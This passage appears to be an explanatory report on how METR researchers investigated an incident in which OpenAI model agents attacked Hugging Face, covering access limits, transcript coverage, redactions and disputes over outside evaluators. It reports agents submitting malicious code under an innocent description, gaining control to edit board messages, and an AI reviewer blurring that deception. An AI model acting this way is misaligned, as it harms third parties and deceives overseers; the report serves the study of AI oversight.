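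OpenAI chose the dates the team could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with the team on seven questions: which models took part, what their instructions were, what they did, why they did it, whether they worked together, whether they hid their actions, and whether the test contributed. The team could not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards or OpenAI's own investigation were adequate, or the later attack on OpenAI's systems. It could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems itself.

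Between visits, the team's set of transcripts grew from about 80 to about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how much was missing, Wijk and colleagues took a random sample of messages from the agents' message board and looked for the runs that had produced them. They found the runs behind only 3 of the 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 messages and put the share whose runs were found at roughly 25–30%.

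For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen with a simple search for runs that had used the board. The team traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that wrote them and another six to a likely run or its script. It concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

The difference matters when a search finds nothing. Suppose an investigator is 99% sure that a run wrote a message but can't find the action in the transcripts. If the run did write it, a search of the later set would miss the action only about 7% of the time, so the probability drops to about 88%. A search of the earlier set would miss it 70–75% of the time, so the probability hardly changes. Incomplete logs can therefore help show that a run wrote a message, but they can do very little to show that it didn't.

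Container resets had erased parts of many transcripts, and others ended early. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. By then, agents had gained enough control to edit or delete messages, although the team saw no sign that any had succeeded. The transcripts didn't record times for individual actions, so the team estimated them from moments when an agent had seen a clock. In tests, these estimates were typically off by 12 seconds, but the worst was off by about nine hours.

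The analysis was probably the weakest part of the method. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the team relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues noticed no outright lies but could not rule them out. A model from a different company would have been a useful check because it would be less likely to have the same blind spots.

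OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the team paraphrased others. It also withheld some details of how the main model was trained and used. According to the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where marked. The team changed some of the report's emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI.

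Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, said these terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. He compared it to investigating a plane crash after someone had destroyed the wreckage, with only days to read the records (Fortune, 2026).

Wijk and colleagues had partly conceded the point in their report. They wrote that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. They acknowledged that these concerns had affected their decisions about drafting, editing and redactions, but stood by their findings. They also praised OpenAI for answering questions and providing more data when asked.

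Wildeford's criticism matters more for some conclusions than for others. The identification doesn't depend on the outside team, because OpenAI had little reason to admit to an attack it hadn't carried out and Hugging Face had its own evidence. The team's estimate that the research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved relies on records OpenAI chose and supplied. OpenAI's own report reaches a similar conclusion, but that is only weak confirmation because both relied on OpenAI's records and OpenAI drew partly on the team's work. The investigation also can't rule out other victims, since it didn't cover attacks unrelated to the one on Hugging Face.

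Outside evaluators' access was still in dispute at the end of 2026. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other groups to study its models from inside the company. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of groups but argued that the agreements fell short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's earlier promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. In *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, Faisal (2026) reports that one of the groups, Apollo Research, has since complained that OpenAI limited its work to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation. Researchers quoted in EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) warned that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion.
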